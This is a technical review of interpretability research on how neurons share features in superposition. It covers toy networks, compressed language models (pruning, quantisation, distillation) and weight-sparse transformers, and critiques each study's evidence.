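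The trained networks seem to do something similar on a larger scale. In the example, the neuron reads and writes an equal combination of the two inputs. This combination is an eigenvector of $M$, which means that $M$ only rescales it, in this case by $m$. Bhagat and colleagues found that each neuron's weights lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors that $M$ multiplies by a positive number. The layer passed on about 50 combinations of inputs and greatly weakened the rest.

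They also set a network's weights by hand, using only $M$. This network beat the 0.083 baseline over a range of mixing strengths, but its loss was higher than the trained network's and its weights were less sparse. They therefore have a better understanding of what the trained network exploits than of how it does so.

Without mixing, 50 neurons cannot beat the obvious solution of ignoring 50 inputs when inputs appear one at a time. The neurons have no biases, so when input $i$ has a positive value $x$, the outputs are $x$ times a fixed list of 100 numbers. The lists for all 100 inputs form a matrix, which should be the identity. But every list is a combination of the output weights of the same 50 neurons, so the matrix has rank at most 50. The squared differences between such a matrix and the $100 \times 100$ identity add up to at least 50, and ignoring 50 inputs gives exactly 50. Negative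 inputs can only add to the error.

Sharing did reduce squared error in Case 1, where the autoencoder applied a ReLU after reading each feature, which removed much of the interference. Here the readout is the last step, so all the interference counts as error.

Bhagat and colleagues also found a likely reason why the original advantage seemed to depend little on sparsity. When each input was present about 5 percent of the time or less, training led to the mixing solution. When each was present 20 percent of the time or more, the network gave about half the inputs a neuron each and added a roughly constant amount to the other outputs, as a bias would. Both solutions beat the baseline at the sparsity used in training, and Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at that sparsity.

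Researchers still use the original network as a test case. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to check a decomposition method, assuming that the network contains 100 mechanisms, one for each input. This may be a fair test of whether the method can find the weights that handle a particular input, but it can't show much about whether the method separates computations in superposition if the network contains none.

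### Raising the errors to a higher power

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, which makes $M$ zero. Each input was present 2 percent of the time, so an example contained two on average. With squared error, the network again served half of the inputs and ignored the rest. They then trained it on the fourth power of the errors, and it served all 100 about equally well.

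The two-input example also explains this change. Without mixing, the shared neuron sends half of whichever input is present to both outputs. If that input is 1, both outputs are wrong by 1/2. Over the two possible inputs, this makes four errors of 1/2, while the neuron that ignores the second input makes one error of 1. The table shows the sum of the errors after each is raised to a power.

| Power | One input ignored | Neuron shared |
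|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.016 |

At power 2 the arrangements tie, and at any higher power sharing is better. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the same threshold in the full network. With powers of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, the network served all the inputs. To measure how evenly it did so, they divided the standard deviation of the 100 inputs' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the inputs have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 with the higher powers. The ratio varied by at most 0.003 across ten random starts.

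A shortage of neurons and a supply of rare features are therefore not always enough to make neurons polysemantic. Both networks had 100 rare features and 50 neurons, but sharing neurons did not lower the loss of the one trained on squared error. Under that loss, a layer with half as many neurons as features loses half of the features, as happened with common features in Case 1. A loss that uses a higher power of the error heavily penalises losing a feature completely, so the network spreads the error across features.

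### The learned code

Because the network has only 10,000 weights, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could examine how it handled all the inputs. The weights into the neurons fall into two clear groups, around 0.34 and around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to five to seven neurons, a set the researchers call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. Two features share about half a neuron on average.

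If a feature has the value 1 and no other is present, each neuron in its codeword receives about 0.34. The other neurons receive about −0.02, which their ReLUs turn into zero. If the feature has the value −1, the codeword neurons output zero and the others receive only about 0.02 each, so the network's outputs stay small, as the task requires. The output weights approximately reverse the input weights, so each feature's output is computed from roughly the same neurons that encode it.

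This code resembles the random designs of Hänni and colleagues in Case 3, and like them it uses fewer neurons but not fewer weights. It has about 550 large input weights and a similar number of large output weights, whereas a layer with 100 neurons could do the task perfectly with 200 nonzero weights.

Braun and colleagues had also inspected their network's weights and correctly observed that several neurons contributed to each input, but this fitted the mixing explanation equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim described the network precisely enough to rebuild it. They kept the learned codewords but replaced all the weights with three numbers: one value for large input weights, one for small input weights, and a scale for the output weights, which they calculated by reversing the input weights. The table compares the fourth-power loss of this network and others with that of the trained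 network.

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Learned codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Best designed codewords, three numbers | 1.12 |
| 50 inputs served, 50 ignored | 28 |
| The same, with a constant added to the ignored outputs | 26 |
| Random network | 56 |

The designed codewords in the second row give every feature five neurons and every neuron ten features, and keep overlaps small. They work as well as the learned ones, so the particular list of features that share a neuron in the trained network has no meaning, as in the incidental sharing of Case 2. Unlike the network in Case 2, this one has to share its neurons somehow to serve every input.

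The individual weights vary in ways the three numbers do not capture, and this variation lowers the loss a little. Neurons that serve more features tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. The researchers do not know what the rest is for.

The large ratios in the table also exaggerate the differences in error, because the loss uses a fourth power. A loss 28 times as large corresponds to typical errors only about 2.3 times as large. In squared error, the order is reversed. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained their own networks on the same task with each input present 1 percent of the time. The mean squared error was 0.00119 for networks trained on the fourth power and 0.00083 for those trained on squared error. The second figure is almost exactly what a network gets by ignoring half the inputs, so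 a comparison by squared error would favour the network with no superposition.

### Why the outputs are too weak

When one feature is present with a positive value, the network trained on the fourth power returns only about 0.81 of that value. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this to interference between features with overlapping codewords, which the network reduces by weakening all its outputs.

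A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the network returns $s$ times the feature's value. The bound on overlaps in Case 1, applied to 100 features and 50 neurons, implies that the unwanted signals in the other 99 outputs are about $0.1s$ each at best. If they are all equal, the fourth powers of the errors add up to

$$(1-s)^4 + 99\,(0.1s)^4.$$

This is smallest when $s$ is about 0.82. The calculation ignores features that occur together and assumes perfectly even interference, so the close agreement with 0.81 is probably partly luck. With squares instead of fourth powers, the best $s$ would be about 1/2, and the error would be about the same as if half of the features were ignored.

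### Moving a feature's activity to other neurons

The rebuilt networks show that codewords are enough to get most of the performance, but not whether the trained network identifies a feature by which neurons are active or by how strongly each one responds. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim recorded how strongly each neuron in feature $i$'s codeword responded, then set the neurons in feature $j$'s codeword to those strengths. If the network identifies features by which neurons are active, it should output feature $j$.

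The researchers tested every pair of features whose codewords have the same length, and the largest output was always $j$. This is direct evidence of how the output weights use the hidden activity, which a low loss could not provide.

However, the test is not very demanding. The large weights are all fairly similar, so the transplanted activity is close to what feature $j$ would have produced. The test also involves only one feature at a time, so it does not check how well the network separates two features whose codewords share a neuron.

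### Larger networks

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, this time with an embedding of 500 dimensions. The errors were again spread over all the features, with a standard deviation 0.06 times the mean. They did not check whether this network had learned the same kind of code.

Borobia and colleagues ran a more independent test. They trained networks with 50, 100, 200 and 400 neurons, each with twice as many features as neurons, using 10 or 20 random starts for each width and loss. From the input weights, they calculated how many on/off features could be present at once before a linear readout with a threshold must fail for some feature in some combination of them.

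With 50 neurons, the limit was four features after training on the fourth power of the error. After training on squared error, the readout could fail with just one. With 400 neurons, the limits were ten for the fourth power and one for squared error. Training on the fourth power therefore raised the limit at both widths.

Random input weights did nearly as well as those trained on the fourth power, with limits of three features at 50 neurons and eight at 400. Most of the ability to tell rare features apart comes from spreading each one over several neurons, which random weights already do. Training improves on this, but the relative gain shrank as the networks grew, perhaps because the larger networks had the same number of training steps as the smaller ones.

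All these networks have a single hidden layer, and their task treats each input separately. In a deeper network, interference from one layer would enter the next and could build up. Hänni and colleagues' designs include extra layers that reduce this interference between computations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether training would produce anything like these layers.

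## Case 5: compressing trained networks

Most networks in the earlier cases were trained at their final size. Compression starts with a network that already works, so researchers can compare its neurons before and after it shrinks. They can delete weights or whole neurons (pruning), store each weight less precisely (quantisation), or train a smaller network to imitate the original (distillation). Some of these methods keep every neuron, so two methods that save the same amount of memory may affect feature sharing differently.

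### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

Merging is easiest to see when each neuron had a single function beforehand. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model whose neurons nearly meet this condition. It has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. Each layer has 8,192 MLP neurons, but at each word position the model keeps the values of only the eight most active and sets the rest to zero.

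To measure how interpretable the neurons are, the researchers sampled 100 of them. For each neuron, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) read the passages that activated the neuron most and wrote a description of it. The model then used only this description to judge whether the neuron was active in 20 new passages, half of which did activate it. The score is the share of correct judgements, so guessing gives 0.5. The table compares the sparse model with three dense ones, which have no limit on how many neurons can be active.

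| Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | no limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The limit on active neurons clearly matters, because the last two models have the same width and very different scores. The evidence that width matters is weaker. The scores of the dense models rise with width, but the intervals of neighbouring models overlap, and each model comes from a single training run.

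The score is also only a rough guide to polysemanticity. A polysemantic neuron could score well with a description such as "cats or cars", while a neuron that performs one useful step in many contexts might score badly because it is hard to describe. The researchers chose active passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron responded, so the test covers weak responses less well. They inspected 20 neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. For example, one responds to loud noises and another to the lesson that a character learns at the end of a story.

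Small groups of these neurons can account for individual predictions. After a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to do, the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. With only 11 neurons active, it still gave "eat" 95 percent of that probability. Of the 16 sentences tested, 15 reached this level with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. Switching off the same neurons did not always remove the prediction, so some predictions probably have a backup route.

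Limiting the number of active neurons makes the model's predictions worse, but extra width can compensate. Korznikov and colleagues estimate from 35 models with different widths and limits that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss. The dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer predicts text about as well as the sparse model with 8,192.

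### From 8,192 neurons to 1,024

Korznikov and colleagues then trained a small dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the sparse model's third layer from the same inputs. They did not limit how many of the small layer's neurons could be active. Its normalised squared error was 0.078, where 0 would be a perfect copy.

To find out where each original neuron had gone, the researchers averaged the activity of every small-layer neuron over the inputs that activated the original one. They then divided each average by the total. If $t_i$ is an original neuron and $s_j$ is a small-layer neuron, the result is

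$$a(s_j \mid t_i) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s_j \mid t_i \text{ active}]}{\sum_k \mathbb{E}[s_k \mid t_i \text{ active}]}.$$

Suppose three small-layer neurons have average activities of 6, 3 and 1 while $t_i$ is active, and all others are inactive. Their shares are 60, 30 and 10 percent, so the first two cover at least 80 percent. The same calculation in the other direction gives the original neurons that go with each small-layer neuron.

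About 20 small-layer neurons covered 80 percent of the activity that went with an original neuron, while covering 80 percent for a small-layer neuron took about 150 original neurons. This asymmetry mostly follows from the sizes of the layers, although Korznikov and colleagues call it the expected signature of superposition. If 8,192 original neurons each have links to 20 small-layer neurons, that makes about 164,000 links, or 160 for each of the 1,024 small-layer neurons. Both 20 and 150 are about 2 percent of their layers. The concentration of the activity is more informative, since it could have been spread over hundreds of small-layer neurons.

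In one small-layer neuron, for example, the four original neurons that contribute most respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon". The "own" neuron promotes words for parts of the body, the "they" neuron promotes verbs, the "together" neuron promotes "again" and "in", and the "upon" neuron promotes expressions of time. It is hard to see what single computation would serve all four, but nobody has tested whether the small-layer neuron performs one.

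The weights are also consistent with the mapping. For each small-layer neuron, the researchers averaged the weight vectors of the original neurons in proportion to their shares in the mapping. The cosine similarity between this average and the neuron's actual weights was about 0.60, compared with about 0.15 when they shuffled the mapping, for both input and output weights. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a polysemantic neuron's weights are a linear combination of the features it encodes. However, almost any weights here would be a linear combination of the original vectors, because each vector has only 256 entries and there are 8,192 originals to combine. The stronger evidence is the similarity to this particular average. A similarity of 0.60 means that the average accounts for 36 percent of the weight vector's squared length.

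### Joint activity and causal use

The mapping records which neurons are active together, but these neurons may do different work. Whenever one original neuron is active, up to seven others are too, and the small layer has to reproduce their combined output. In "Once upon a time", one original neuron might respond to "upon" and another to the opening of a story. If the two are always active together, the mapping gives both the same small-layer neurons, even if each small-layer neuron does the work of only one of them.

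This affects the finding on features that occur together. Korznikov and colleagues measured the distance between two original neurons' shares, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance was about 0.29 for pairs that were active together at least 32 times as often as chance would predict, and 0.44 for pairs that tended to be active together less often than chance would predict. They infer that the small layer puts features that occur together into the same neurons.

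This would be the opposite of the simplest prediction from Case 1, where independent features could share because they rarely occurred together. It could still be correct, since the autoencoders in Case 1 sometimes merged correlated features when they had too few dimensions. But the mapping would give a similar result even without merging, because two neurons that are active on the same inputs get their shares from the same small-layer activity.

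The other distance, 0.44, is surprisingly small. If each original neuron had a random set of 20 small-layer neurons, the distance between two sets would be about 0.8. Some small-layer neurons are therefore probably active for a large share of inputs and appear in many sets. They might be very polysemantic, or they might do something general that most outputs depend on.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities with a causal test, by fixing one small-layer neuron at zero and measuring which original neurons' contributions the layer no longer reproduces. The test in Case 4 that moved a feature's activity to other neurons would also work. A neuron's output weights already provide some evidence beyond joint activity, because the mapping does not use them. However, training on squared error would tend to make those weights resemble the average output for the inputs that activate the neuron.

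### Width or the missing limit

The small layer has an eighth as many neurons as the original and lacks the original's limit on how many can be active. Either change could have mixed the features, but the scores of the models trained from scratch suggest that the missing limit may matter more. Removing the limit at 8,192 neurons lowers the score from 0.866 to 0.667, and then narrowing the dense model to 1,024 neurons lowers it to 0.605. In this order, removing the limit accounts for about three quarters of the total drop.

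The split might be different if the narrowing came first. Korznikov and colleagues trained and released a model with 1,024 neurons per layer and a limit of eight, but they report no scores for it or for the neurons of the imitation layer. The number of weights in the imitation layer fell from about 4.2 million to 0.5 million along with the number of neurons, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two shortages.

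The imitation may also have left some features out. In another experiment on the same layer, the researchers trained a transcoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. With 8,192 units and eight active at a time, its error was about 0.01, roughly an eighth of the small dense layer's. The dense layer's extra error could come from interference, from ignoring some of the original neurons, or both. Its average error could be low even if it had lost a neuron that rarely activates.

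Within these limits, the experiment is good evidence that a dense layer can use heavily mixed neurons to imitate specialised ones, and that this happens with features learned from text as well as invented features. The researchers tried only one layer and one compression ratio, so the results don't show how polysemanticity changes with width.

### Removing weights and keeping the neurons

An older experiment gave a very different result. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, asked whether pruning ResNet-50, an image classifier, would make its units more or less interpretable. They removed the 20 percent of weights closest to zero, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. They repeated these steps many times. Every unit stayed in the network, but with fewer and fewer connections.

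To decide whether a unit was interpretable, they compared the parts of images that activated it most with areas that people had labelled, such as "dog" or "grass". A unit counted as interpretable if the overlap was more than 5 percent of the two areas combined. This threshold is lenient, because two areas of equal size need to share only about a tenth of each.

The number of interpretable units, among 2,048 near the end of the network, stayed about the same until only 16.8 percent of the weights remained. It then declined gradually, with little loss until less than 10 percent remained. Accuracy followed a similar path and was a percentage point lower when 10 percent of the weights remained. Pruning did not make the units more interpretable at any stage.

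With 89 percent of the weights removed, nearly 80 percent of the units that were interpretable at first still were, and about 70 percent of those still matched the same concept. So a little over half of the originally interpretable units kept their concept, and other units took the place of those that did not.

The test can't establish that the units stayed monosemantic. A unit that responds to both dogs and metal poles can match the label "dog" before and after pruning, so the count won't change if pruning adds or removes the response to poles. The experiment does show that a network can lose most of its weights without losing units that match recognisable concepts.

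Removing neurons may have a different effect from removing individual weights because it leaves fewer neurons to represent the remaining features. Deleting half of the neurons in each of two adjacent layers removes three quarters of the weights between those layers, whereas deleting the same number of weights one by one can leave every neuron in use.

Deleting individual weights can even separate features. If a neuron has a weight of 0.9 from fur and 0.1 from metal, pruning by size removes the metal weight first. But small weights can also cancel interference, and removing those makes the neuron less accurate. Frankle and Bau's result suggests that neither effect dominated, or that retraining compensated. They suspected that deleting whole filters, the image network's equivalent of neurons, might give different results. With fewer filters, a network might have to mix more concepts in each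 one, but if the deleted filters were never necessary, the rest could stay as they were.

In the bachelor's thesis *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, Plettscher deleted whole neurons from toy networks with 16 to 64 known features and then retrained the networks. Plettscher scored each neuron's polysemanticity by dividing the sum of all the features' effects on it by the largest effect, so a neuron that responds equally to two features scores 2. Plettscher expected the scores to rise as neurons were deleted.

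The score did not rise consistently with pruning. In one linear network, it was about the same after 70 percent of the parameters were removed. In another it rose by more than 5 percent, but it fluctuated by as much between neighbouring levels of pruning. In the second of four experiments with ReLUs, it fell by about 5 percent, or 11 percent when training had also used dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. Plettscher's explanation is that pruning removed neurons for less relevant features, and the remaining neurons did not need to take over those features. Case 1 gives a theoretical reason to expect this when features are common, but these networks were not a strong test of what happens when neurons are scarce. They began with many more neurons than features and produced only two output numbers, so they could ignore much of the information in the features.

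### Pruning and rounding without retraining

Recent studies of pruned language models usually skip retraining. Without it, the neurons cannot reorganise to suit the smaller network, so these studies mainly measure how well representations survive pruning. They also track feature directions found by sparse autoencoders and seldom examine individual neurons.

The damage from pruning depends on which weights it removes. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, whereas a method called Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. A weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually about 10 contributes about 1 to the neuron's total, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of about 0.2 contributes only about 0.1. Magnitude pruning would therefore remove the 0.1 weight first, and Wanda would remove the 0.5 weight first.

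Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, show that the average squared change in a layer's output limits how much worse an existing autoencoder can become at reconstructing that output. In four language models, they found that autoencoders worked better after Wanda than after magnitude pruning, and that middle layers were the most sensitive. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) also reports that existing autoencoders worked well on two models pruned with Wanda.

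However, an autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activity well even when the model no longer works. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) used Wanda, a pruning method, to remove half of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is in effect choosing between, rose from 64 to 34,020. Yet an autoencoder trained on the original model left only 2.4 percent of the variance in the pruned model's activity unexplained, compared with 1.1 percent for the original.

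Borobia and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on the original and pruned models and matched features between them by direction. Rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30 percent of Gemma 3's weights, 76 percent of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15 percent of the most frequent fifth. The researchers suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many features share, so removing weights is more likely to disturb them.

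The autoencoders themselves may explain part of this pattern. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts shared fewer than 4 percent of their features, whereas 50 to 80 percent of features still had a match after light pruning. The second figure is almost certainly so high because the autoencoders for the original and pruned models had the same random start. A rarely active unit gets few training updates, so it may stay close to its starting direction in both autoencoders and therefore match.

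Borobia and colleagues also switched off features one at a time and found that those with good matches mattered no more to the output than those with poor ones. This result is hard to interpret because, to switch off a feature, they replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which left 37 percent of the variance unexplained in Gemma 3. Most of the measured effect probably came from this replacement, which would make any two groups of features look alike.

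Keeping one autoencoder fixed avoids the problem of random starts. Duan (2026) did this in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* while rounding the weights of two language models to fewer and fewer bits. A feature counted as surviving if its activity in the rounded model correlated above 0.9 with its activity in the original. The table shows the share of features that survived and the change in perplexity, both in percent.

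| Bits per weight | Gemma-2-2B: survived | Perplexity | Pythia-70M: survived | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1 | +2.6 | 98.3 | +1.0 |
| 7 | 81.3 | −5.6 | 86.3 | +2.3 |
| 6 | 51.3 | +4.0 | 62.4 | +14.7 |
| 5 | 27.7 | +17.7 | 38.0 | +71.2 |
| 4 | 12.4 | +46.1 | 14.5 | +371.1 |

At six bits, nearly half of Gemma's features had changed noticeably, although its perplexity was only 4 percent higher. None of those features had a correlation below 0.5, so rounding had degraded them without destroying them. Features that were never strongly active were the most likely to change. In the quarter of features with the lowest peak activity, 5 percent showed no noticeable change, compared with 92 percent in the quarter with the highest.

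Duan also pruned each model until its perplexity was close to that of the six-bit version, which meant removing 16 to 18 percent of the weights. Pruning and rounding damaged mostly the same features. Of the features that did not survive at least one method, about 80 to 85 percent survived neither. Rounding removes no neurons and few if any connections, so a shortage of either probably has little to do with this damage. More likely, both methods add errors to the network's activity, and these errors obscure weak features first.

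### Narrower students

Distillation does let the smaller network reorganise. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) distilled Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024 (the number of values each layer passes on), into five students with widths from 128 to 1,024. Narrower students matched the original's predictions less well. The KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical, was 1.32 at a width of 128 and 0.59 at 1,024.

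Sarkar and Deka argue that narrow students lose features because they run out of room. Using a sparse autoencoder, they counted about 28,700 features in one layer, each present on average at 0.76 percent of positions. They took a formula from the theory of compressed sensing, which deals with recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If $q$ is the probability that a feature is present, a layer of width $d$ can hold about

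$$\frac{d}{q \ln(1/q)}$$

features. For $q = 0.0076$, this is about 27 per dimension. A student with 128 dimensions would then keep about 3,400 features and lose 25,000.

This predicts something different from the experiment with the Sparse Transformer. If every layer holds 27 features per dimension, a narrower student has fewer features, packed just as tightly. Its neurons could be as polysemantic as the original's.

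The students' losses are consistent with this account but don't establish it. Sarkar and Deka fitted the prediction to five losses after adjusting its scale and adding a constant, and a good fit to so few points is weak evidence. The narrower students also had far fewer parameters, 18 million at the smallest width and 405 million at the largest, so their losses may have been higher for other reasons. The feature count could not have come out much higher, because the autoencoder had only 32,768 units. The formula also fails for common features, because it implies that a layer can hold unlimited features as $q$ approaches 1.

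Most importantly, Sarkar and Deka did not measure the students' features. They trained simple classifiers on the hidden activity to detect six broad properties of a text, such as whether it was French or about sport. The classifiers worked nearly as well on the narrowest student as on the original, with an average change of 1.3 percentage points. They infer that the students lost thousands of fine details but kept the broad concepts. That is plausible, but averaged word vectors might be enough to recognise French, so the test is weak evidence of how the students represent it.

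A layer can also represent fewer features while its neurons become more polysemantic. If ten neurons each represent a different feature, the layer has ten features and no sharing. If the same neurons represent only five features, each spread over four neurons, then each neuron responds to two features on average. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) suggests that dropout has this effect, because it favours storing each feature in several neurons in case one is off. In small networks trained on logic tasks, dropout reduced the estimated number of features by up to half, most sharply in the narrowest networks.

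### Large and small versions of the same kind of model

Another way to study size is to compare models trained at different scales. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and vision models with up to 5 billion. They looked for neurons that recur across separately trained models. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart, judged by how strongly their activities correlated on the same inputs.

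Larger models had more matched neurons, but the number grew only as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Over that fifty-fold increase, the number of matched neurons would grow about 7 to 15 times, so their share of the total would fall by a factor of three to seven.

The matched neurons also became more selective as the models grew. In the language models, their output weights increasingly favoured small sets of tokens, while those of the other neurons showed little selectivity at any model size. For the vision models, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 whether the images that most activated a neuron had a single feature in common. In larger models, it answered yes more often for matched neurons and less often for the rest.

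In one test, a matched neuron from a model with 6.9 billion parameters picked out JavaScript from code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 from random selection.

If these measures are a fair guide to polysemanticity, larger models have more monosemantic neurons and more polysemantic ones. In the toy networks of Case 2, extra width made neurons more monosemantic because the number of features stayed the same. A larger language model can use its extra neurons to represent rarer features that a smaller one would drop. Dravid and colleagues explain their results this way, proposing that the most useful features get cleaner neurons while a growing number of minor features share the rest. Their theory assumes that every model has more features than neurons, so its agreement with the data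 is not separate evidence of a shortage of neurons.

The language-model measure also depends only on what a neuron promotes in the output. It would give a high score to a neuron that promotes "John" both in passages about password crackers and in passages about the Gospels. That is reasonable if the neuron has one function, but the measure may miss unrelated inputs that lead to the same output.

Earlier findings are mixed. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites one study that found a positive correlation between monosemanticity and a model's capacity, and another in which making a model less monosemantic improved its performance.

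### Polysemanticity against size

There is no single curve, because the result depends on what shrinks. When researchers remove weights, keep the neurons and retrain, the best available evidence is a flat line that lasts until accuracy begins to fall. That line comes from one image classifier and a measure that can overlook second meanings. (Case 6 covers language models that have few nonzero weights from the start.)

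The three dense models trained by Korznikov and colleagues come closest to giving a curve for the number of neurons. Their scores fall from 0.667 to 0.605 and then 0.565 as the width falls from 8,192 to 1,024 and then 256. The decline is gentle for a 32-fold reduction, but even the widest model was not very interpretable, and the narrowest was already close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The score could not have fallen much further even if the neurons had become far more polysemantic.

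The toy models suggest that compression affects polysemanticity in stages. Removing neurons that the network does not need should have little effect. Once neurons are scarce, sharing should increase as long as it harms performance less than dropping features would. After that, the network should lose features, and its neurons may stop becoming more polysemantic, or even become less so. The studies in this case are consistent with different stages, but no study has followed one trained network through all of them. The 35 models that Korznikov and colleagues released would be a good place to start. Someone could distil the same layer into several widths, with and without a limit on active neurons, and use ablation to count how many of the original neurons' functions each new neuron performs.

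## Case 6: language models in which most weights are zero

The image classifier in Case 5 learned its units before pruning removed most of its weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead made language models sparse during training. In the sparsest of these models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Their neurons seem to mix features less than those of dense models do, which suggests that having few parameters does not force neurons to share features.

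### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are small transformers that predict the next token of Python code. Most have eight layers and a width of 2,048. After every training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in each matrix, using the same fraction for every matrix, and set the rest to zero. They also apply this limit to the biases and token embeddings. A weight at zero can become nonzero again if the next update makes it large enough to be among those kept.

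Training starts with a dense network, and the permitted number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training (or the first 80 percent, for the largest and sparsest models). The network can therefore learn which connections to keep, unlike the networks in Case 2, whose connections are random and fixed.

The one dense part of the model is a table of how likely each token is to follow any other, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

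The models also have mild activation sparsity. In most places inside each layer, they keep the quarter of the values with the largest magnitude and set the rest to zero. Korznikov and colleagues' model (Case 5) has a much stricter limit on active neurons but no limit on the number of nonzero weights.

### Measuring the size of a circuit

The layers of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each entry in the list is called a residual channel. Gao and colleagues treat a network as a graph whose nodes are its neurons, its attention channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes a residual channel. The edges are the nonzero weights between them.

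The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. In one, it must close a string with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must choose between `.add` and `+=`, depending on whether a variable is a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performs it. The search trades performance against the number of nodes kept, and fixes the others at their average activity over the training data. The remaining circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 0.86. The final measure is the number of edges in this circuit, averaged over the tasks.

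By this measure, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the nodes in a circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

Part of the 16-fold difference follows directly from the zeros. The search removes nodes, not individual edges, so if ten channels feed ten neurons in a dense circuit, all 100 weights count, even if the task needs only a few of them. Drori (2026) avoided this problem in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* by counting nodes. Drori trained two-layer models on short stories and tested them on three language tasks. The sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense one on two tasks. On the third, only some did, and the difference was smaller. Sparse models therefore often use fewer components for a task, but the 16-fold figure probably overstates how much less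 tangled they are.

### Fewer weights or more neurons

Gao and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights and the width separately.

| Change | Nonzero weights per neuron | Circuits | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same width | fewer | smaller | worse |
| Greater width, same number of nonzero weights | fewer | smaller | better |

Both changes leave each neuron with fewer connections and make circuits smaller. The number of connections per neuron therefore seems to affect circuit size more than the total number of nonzero weights does. When that total falls at a fixed width, the model gets worse at predicting code, but its circuits don't become more tangled.

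A wider model predicts better with the same number of nonzero weights because it has more places to put them. Any arrangement of weights that fits in the narrower model also fits in the wider one, with the extra neurons left unused.

Having few connections discourages mixing because a mixed concept takes more weights to read. Suppose two concepts occupy two residual channels. If each concept has its own channel, a neuron can read either one with one weight. If the concepts are rotated by 45 degrees, as in the fur and metal example near the beginning, the neuron needs two weights to read either one. With 100 concepts rotated across 100 channels, it could need 100. A dense network has all those weights anyway, but in a sparse network each extra weight takes the place of one that could have done something else.

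The limit on weights therefore favours aligning concepts with individual channels, even though an ordinary residual stream has no activation function to distinguish its axes from other directions. The limit also makes unrelated features less likely to share a neuron because, as in Case 1, sharing saves neurons but not weights. This fits the logic tasks in Case 3, where using more neurons with the same number of weights improved accuracy. The expectation that fewer parameters lead to more sharing applies to limits on neurons rather than weights.

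Zeros also make a network easier to interpret. In a dense network, it is hard to tell whether a small weight between two neurons is useful or is an interference weight, a by-product of overlapping features. A forum post from the same project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes the absence of interference weights as the method's main advantage.

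### Closing a string

The clearest circuit is the one that matches quotation marks. It has 12 nodes and nine edges, and works in two steps.

The first step takes place in the first MLP layer. The tokens in this task are an opening parenthesis followed by a quote. One residual channel carries double quotes and another carries single quotes, and two neurons read both channels. The "quote detector" neuron is positive for both kinds of quote, while the "quote type" neuron is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.

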